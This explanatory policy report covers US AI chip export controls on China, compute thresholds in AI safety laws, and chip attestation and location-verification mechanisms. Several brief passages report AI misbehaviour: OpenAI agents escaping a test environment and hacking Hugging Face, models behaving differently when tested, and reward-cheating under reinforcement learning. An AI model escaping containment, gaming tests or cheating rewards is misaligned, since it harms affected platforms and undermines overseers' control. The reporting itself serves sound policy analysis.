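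Much of the delay came from the Chinese side. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By late 2025 Nvidia was selling almost no H20s. Each H200 purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Officials considered capping the total below 200,000 chips, partly to protect Chinese chip makers, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

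Beijing also wanted buyers to keep most of their H200s outside mainland China and pointed them to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* shows that Hong Kong didn't have enough data centre capacity for this. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so one company's allowance of 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts, and the 500,000 H200s Nvidia reportedly held for Chinese customers would need 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of 581 megawatts, which was already in use.

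Licences are therefore a poor measure of how many chips reach China. The approvals alarmed Congress, but Beijing's purchasing rules kept out nearly all the chips that BIS had licensed.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips without importing any. As BIS tightened the controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). New data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

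It had been unclear whether this was legal. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS acted without the bill, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips going into a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and about 20 other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide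 that much computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

Because the limit is in TPP, the number of chips it allows falls as chips get faster:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,840 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

At full rated speed, 757 H100s could do the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B in about 14 weeks. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of that size without a licence, but training a leading model of 2026 within the limit would take far too long.

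The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, though the administration had loosened controls on the country four months earlier.

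Most controversially, BIS now argues that its October 2023 rules already barred exporting chips to third countries to serve Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable, and a company that built a data centre relying on the old advice could challenge those statements in court.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer. In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether it had diverted AI chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025. BIS added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, together with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

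The listing followed a scandal. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after President Trump intervened.

Before Megaspeed, BIS had last added a company to the Entity List in October 2025. It had also held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

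Experts also disagree about which chips the Megaspeed listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says it lacks the usual footnote that extends a ban to foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS rejects this and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

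So far the Commerce Department has been able to tighten or loosen these limits without asking Congress, but the AI Overwatch Act would change that. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026 that the latest version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. The version that a House committee approved in January included a ban of at least two years and let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

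The Match Act deals with the machines that make chips. The most important suppliers outside the United States are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The act directs US officials to negotiate matching restrictions with allied governments and, after a set period, to impose American controls on those companies directly. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current one allows it with US permission. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

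Congressional leaders have agreed to attach both acts to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to track where their chips go.

### Estimates of smuggling

Analysts estimate chip smuggling from court cases, market reports and gaps in sales data, and their results vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI estimated that the total through the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months of 2025.

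*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that over a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips reached China through grey markets. That estimate isn't a good measure of smuggling, since Nvidia could lawfully sell such chips to most Chinese customers when the chips were new.

If Epoch AI's lower estimate is right, smugglers brought in more than ten times as much computing power as the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had legally received by August 2026.

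### Huawei's output and China's share

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, though some analysts thought it could make several times as many. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts Huawei's capacity for 2026 at about 750,000.

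Depending on the model, Ascend chips have about 50–75% of the H100's TPP, so 750,000 of them would match roughly 380,000 to 570,000 H100s. The chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers would have matched at least 880,000 H100s, or 1.5 to 2.3 times Huawei's yearly capacity.

Foreign factories also made some of Huawei's earlier chips. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. It now has to rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. McGuire, who favours the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls in his estimate because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's.

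The best survey of where the world's AI computing power is located dates from early 2025. Epoch AI researchers found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the large AI clusters they could identify, and China had about 15%. Those clusters made up only 10–20% of the world's total capacity, and Chinese operators have become more secretive, so China's real share could be quite different. The survey also counts chips by location, so China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

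### What Chinese developers lack

Chinese developers say fairly consistently that they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. According to an unconfirmed leaked transcript from 2026, Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000. If that is accurate, Huawei met 8% of one large customer's demand.

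In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the best American models because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power, while American companies could devote much more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

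These people have some reason to exaggerate, because a shortage excuses weaker models and may help persuade Beijing to allow more imports. But DeepSeek's account of V3.2 is specific, and companies rarely publicize their own products' weaknesses.

Software is a problem as well as supply. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. The site also reports that Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips but probably still train their best ones on Nvidia's.

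Chinese and American models are closer than the hardware figures would lead one to expect. Epoch AI calculated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese developers can learn from published research, and American companies accuse some of them of training on the outputs of American models. Both would keep the gap small even if China had far less computing power.

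### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls say chips are the one important input China can't yet make well enough. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote that the H200 was generations ahead of what China could make itself (Moolenaar, 2025). Mast argued that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely.

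The figures for computing power support the view that the controls have held China back. Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, and the approved Nvidia and AMD chips would have added more computing power than Huawei can produce in a year. The evidence on models is weaker. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it can't show how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without them. The controls also had loopholes. Until April 2025 Chinese companies could buy chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, first the H800 and then the H20, and until November 2026 they could rent almost any chip abroad. Stricter controls might have produced a wider gap.

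Opponents say the controls created a competitor. Huang has called them a failure that fuelled Huawei's rise, and says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. CSIS, which has less at stake, makes a similar one, writing that Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in domestic chip makers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

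China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. The controls probably changed what Chinese companies would buy more than what the government wanted. A company that could get H100s had little reason to accept a slower chip with immature software. Once it couldn't get them, it had to help make the domestic chip usable, and Huawei gained customers whose engineers could find and fix the chip's problems.

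That change may be hard to undo. When Washington offered the H200 again, Beijing let in only a small number, even though its own AI companies were short of chips. It accepted slower AI development for a while to keep customers for Huawei. Allowing more American chip sales, or even repealing the controls, would therefore not restore Nvidia's old position or stop the shift to Chinese chips that the controls encouraged.

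Both effects can be real, because they work at different speeds. The chip shortage affects Chinese companies now, while the benefit to Huawei depends on factories that take years to build and on machines it can't easily buy. The Match Act targets those machines. If it slows SMIC's expansion, the shortage will last longer. If China learns to make its own equipment in the meantime, performance limits on American chips will matter much less.

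## Have legal thresholds on training compute held up?

Thresholds on training compute have become a poor guide to what a model can do, although they still identify most of the companies that train the largest models. The United States, the European Union and three American states set their thresholds at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below 10²⁶. Developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability, and some of the ways they now improve models don't count towards the total.

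### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers who want developers to test dangerous models before release need a way to identify those models early. A developer knows a model's training compute in advance, but can only measure its abilities once it exists.

Large training runs were also hard to hide. At full rated speed, about 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Chips in a long run more typically reach a third of that speed, so the developer would need 39,000 of them and a site that draws roughly 67 megawatts.

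Compute also tracked ability fairly well at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from a newsletter on AI policy, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, they would have done:

25,000 chips × 312 trillion operations a second × 95 days = 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations

At a third of full speed, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered GPT-4, the best model when lawmakers were drafting these rules, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ applied only to models trained with at least about five times as much compute.

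Newer chips have made such runs less conspicuous. Unlike US export rules, the laws count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. A developer that trains in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its V3 model, could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on about 2,200 Rubin chips, at a site drawing around 10 megawatts.

### The five sets of rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have required regular reports.

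The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because it has many business users.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which applies only to developers and kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

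| Rule | Operations | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
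| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Leading models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

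backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. This matters because SB 53 counts that stage too. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, to have used more than 10²⁶.

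If Nesov is right, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single model above the line. But most of the law's duties cover only models above the line. Anthropic must publish a report on safety testing when it releases one of those, but SB 53 doesn't require a report for a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even if that model is among the best in the world. The EU's line is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of these models.

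Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. He now thinks that several of them took less than 10²⁶. If a close observer can be wrong by a factor of three, a regulator can't tell from outside whether a model is just above the threshold or well below it, and has to ask for the developer's records.

### How fast the line erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It rises as researchers find better training methods, data and model designs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an early example from image recognition, where the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

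Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many overlapping tests on one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their estimate is that algorithmic efficiency now improves about sixfold a year. If so, a model as good as one that took 10²⁶ operations takes this much a year later:

10²⁶ / 6 = 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a tenfold gain every two to five years across several fields, or about 1.6-fold to threefold a year.

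| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

Biden signed his order slightly more than three years ago. At the sixfold annual rate, about 180 H100s running at a third of their rated speed could now train a model in 90 days that is as capable as one that would have taken 10²⁶ operations then. Some of the sixfold gain may come from developers training their models on the kinds of question that appear in tests, in which case general ability has improved more slowly. Even at threefold a year, the 10²⁶ threshold now corresponds to a much more capable model than it did when Biden signed the order.

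This affects more than the state laws. backslashN argues that it undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a secret project could use a smaller cluster. Nesov is less pessimistic. He guesses that training Fable took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the new training methods of 2026 cut the requirement to a third, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶.

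### Computation the thresholds miss

Some computation that makes a model more capable happens after training. Reasoning models, for example, write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If a model with 70 billion weights writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, the answer takes 100 times as much computation (7 × 10¹⁵ operations instead of 7 × 10¹³). None of this computation counts towards a training threshold, however much it improves the answer.

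Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another gap. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then 10²⁵ to train a small one on its outputs, the small model may come close to the large one on many tasks with a total 20 times lower. The EU's law closes part of the gap by counting the computation used to generate training data, but generating the outputs may take little computation compared with training the stronger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. A distiller in another country, working from a public chatbot's answers, would be harder to catch under any of these laws.

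### Could lawmakers move the line?

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that the measure is crude but defend it as a first filter. A threshold spares universities and small companies any paperwork and lets regulators look more closely at the few developers above it. Thresholds can also be updated. The Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

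*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable if the duties are light, since a poorly placed threshold then does little harm to the companies above it. But it still leaves the public without information about the models below it.

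Adjusting the threshold is hard. Lawmakers would have to lower it as training methods improve to keep covering every model of a given ability, but raise it to exclude older, weaker models. At the sixfold rate, the threshold would now be about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. That would cover many inefficient older models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, which took about 14 times as many operations to train and is far weaker than the models that worry regulators today.

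Lawmakers who wanted to cover only the few largest developers would instead raise the threshold as budgets grow. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large model, planned for 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would still easily cover that model, which is the best argument for keeping it as a filter for companies.

### Revenue, testing and loss

Laws can also use measures other than compute to decide which companies they cover. Revenue is easy to check, and better training methods don't make it a less useful test, which is presumably why all three state laws use it alongside compute. But a revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has no products. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, tried to cover such laboratories with a longer list of tests, including a valuation above $10 billion, more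 than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 AI staff, and training above 10²⁶ operations or whatever figure a commission later set.

These tests pick out companies, but the danger depends on what their models can do, and the federal government has already acted on that basis. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 over hacking concerns, weeks after similar concerns had blocked Fable. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Testing what a model can do addresses the danger more directly, but it can only happen once the model exists, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

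In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on loss limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A clear advantage of loss over compute is that it improves when training methods do.

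It misses reinforcement learning, however. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general ability index from Epoch AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

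A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He prefers to combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic would have to follow such rules, and it competes with the company whose proposal he is criticising.

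### Enforcement so far

The first serious test of SB 53 had little to do with compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

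California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks in November. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a developer under the compute-based rules yet. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

In the same week as the lawsuit, a panel convened by Newsom proposed much stronger rules. They include mandatory testing by licensed auditors, incident reports within 48 hours and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could then cap that amount, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid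 plan to stop rogue AI*. The cap would cover a company's ongoing use of its chips, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training a smaller model. But to enforce it, the state would have to know what the chips were doing, which is much harder than adding up the operations in one training run. None of this is law, and legislators return on 7 December.

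## How could a chip report its location or limit its own use?

Current AI chips can prove who made them and which firmware they run, and a server that times their replies can show that a chip is within a certain distance. Existing chips need only new software or firmware for this location check, and researchers have tried it on Nvidia's H100. Most proposals to meter a chip's work or stop a chip that has no valid permit have not yet been built. Versions that could withstand physical tampering would need new silicon and probably wouldn't be widespread before 2032.

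### Keys, signatures and firmware

Every mechanism starts with a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer builds into the chip and that should never leave it. The chip signs messages with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

In a toy version, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the message 5, the chip raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

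5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14

The signature is 14. The receiver checks it by raising it to the 3rd power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5

This matches the message, so the signer must have had the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7. Real chips use far longer numbers, usually with a different formula, and no existing computer can work backwards to the private key.

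The manufacturer also signs a certificate that lists the chip's public key, so others can verify that the key belongs to a genuine chip. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key a location check would need, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

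Manufacturers sign firmware too. Before releasing a new version, the manufacturer condenses it into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash. Changing a single bit of the firmware changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. In secure boot, the chip starts from a small program built permanently into the silicon, which checks the firmware's signature before running it. Each stage then checks the next. Many chips also have rollback protection, which rejects old firmware even if the manufacturer signed it.

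Attestation uses the key to report the result to someone else:

1. The verifier, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip combines that number with the hash of the firmware it has loaded, signs both and sends them back.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

The random number shows that the answer is new. A correct answer proves that a chip with this key is running approved firmware now. It doesn't show where the chip is, who is using it or what it is computing.

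These parts are widely used commercially. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check the chips in its data centres remotely. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the research organisation RAND each published a detailed proposal for using them to govern AI chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* argued that leading chips already had much of what was needed, but that companies hadn't designed these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

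Five proposals build on these parts:

| Mechanism | What the chip does | What it needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Signs a reply that a server times | Software, possibly a firmware update | Prototype on H100s |
| Offline licensing | Stops or slows down without a renewed permit | Firmware for a basic version, new silicon for a robust one | Published designs |
| Connection limits | Exchanges data quickly only with approved chips | Firmware, probably new silicon | Proposal |
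| Metering | Reports signed totals of its work | Existing counters, plus new silicon to protect them | Counters exist, but not secure ones |
| Flexible guarantees | Checks its work against rules that can change | New silicon and a sealed enclosure | No working prototype |

### Timing a reply

A location check combines attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds:

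- The signal took at most 10/2 = 5 milliseconds each way.
- The chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away.

The chip may be much closer, because network equipment and indirect cables add delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that a cautious regulator could instead base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 kilometres a second, which no signal can exceed. The limit would then be 1,500 kilometres.

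Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, roughly 2,000 kilometres from Sanya, the nearest large city in mainland China. A 10-millisecond reply then rules out mainland China at either speed. The margin is much smaller near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a reply to a landmark on the Taiwanese side would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, even at the speed of light in fibre.

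A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went via Stockholm and Munich, covering about 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500. From the delay, a landmark could conclude only that the sender was somewhere within 11,050 kilometres. IAPS tested the stricter limit of 300,000 kilometres per second on real network delays and expected that lawful chips would often fail to prove their location, perhaps more than half the time.

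More landmarks narrow down the chip's location, because it must lie where all their circles overlap. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each landmark measure the delay about 20 times and keep the shortest. Congestion can only lengthen the delay, so the shortest one gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. The landmarks can also time messages to each other, which shows how delay relates to distance in their part of the network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using past measurements to calculate the chip's most likely location.

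*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports the best published measurements. Using 167 public landmarks, its method placed an older Nvidia GPU, the V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a B200, which had landmarks nearby, to within 44 kilometres. An error of 270 kilometres is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Taiwan from the mainland.

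GPS would be far more precise, but satellite signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre, and IAPS considers GPS too easy to falsify. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which the systems sold to one customer keep confirming that they are near each other. These checks show that the group is still together, but not where it is.

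Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre will pass every check. A chip can also reply only when it is powered and online. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a landmark therefore gets no reply from chips in a warehouse or on a ship, where smugglers often divert them. After a chip is installed, a missing reply can still prompt an inquiry if the regulator has a registry of which chips should be replying.

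Avellar and Grunewald think officials and companies could introduce the checks in about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year, with the higher figure about the price of 350 B200s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method's feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require "potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him that it could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

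The evidence favours Foster's account. Researchers have demonstrated basic location checks on H100s using ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks, and Nvidia's tracking software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Neither shows how well the method works when an owner doesn't cooperate.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed replies followed by physical inspections are the best available approach. It predicts that they will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government requires one.

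### Permits that run out

Unlike a location check, offline licensing can stop the chip. The regulator or manufacturer issues a digital permit for a particular chip, valid for a fixed time or number of operations. The chip checks the permit's signature, counts down as it works, and slows or shuts down when the permit runs out. The system is "offline" because the chip needs no constant network connection. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), staff could also request and deliver renewals by hand.

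An H100 running at its full rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second for 30 days does:

990 × 10¹² × 2.6 million seconds = 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

If each permit covered that amount, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would use up about 3,900 permits. The regulator could ask what the chips were for before renewing so many. It couldn't tell from the permits alone, because a chip used to answer customers' questions uses up its permit in the same way.

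CNAS argues that these permits differ from a remote off switch because nobody can cancel a permit that the chip already holds. A shorter permit gives the regulator more control but leaves the owner less time to fix a renewal problem. CNAS also suggests that issuing a permit could require several parties to agree, such as a government and the manufacturer.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a basic version that a firmware update could deliver. It estimates that existing AI chips could support this version within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. The H100 appears to have one of these features, rollback protection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says Nvidia's current version is probably not secure enough, so a reliable system might need new chips.

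*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the controls into new chips. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each check the permit and control an essential circuit nearby. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100, or 0.5%. Designing such a chip and replacing older ones would take years. Each renewal would also require data to leave the chip. Although this is only about 10 kilobytes, some data centres are cut off from outside networks for security and may not want to release any data.

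Some companies already sell chips with licences that switch certain features on or off, but nobody appears to have demonstrated a full offline licensing system on an AI accelerator. Foster plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to run, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. If the bill passed soon, the firmware version of licensing would probably be the only one available.

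### Limits on which chips may connect

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while running a finished model takes far fewer. RAND's 2024 paper therefore proposed a "fixed set", which lets a chip communicate only with certain other chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a similar idea, bandwidth bottlenecking, in which chips would have fast connections within a limited group and slower ones to anything outside it. Each chip could use attestation to check its neighbour's identity before opening a fast link.

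Suppose the limit is 256 H100s. At a third of their rated speed, they would do about 6.6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, a tenth of what it took to train Llama 3 70B. But the trained model fits on two H100s at 16 bits per weight, so a hospital or bank could still run it within the limit.

A fixed set would affect only buyers who wanted a large cluster, unlike the slower links on the A800. It might also let the government leave gaming cards alone, since players don't connect hundreds of them.

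The right group size would shrink as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, after one year 256 chips could train a model that would previously have required 1,536. CNAS therefore wants exporters to be able to change the limit after the sale. That requires updatable firmware, and a limit strong enough for untrusted buyers would probably also require new silicon.

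### Metering

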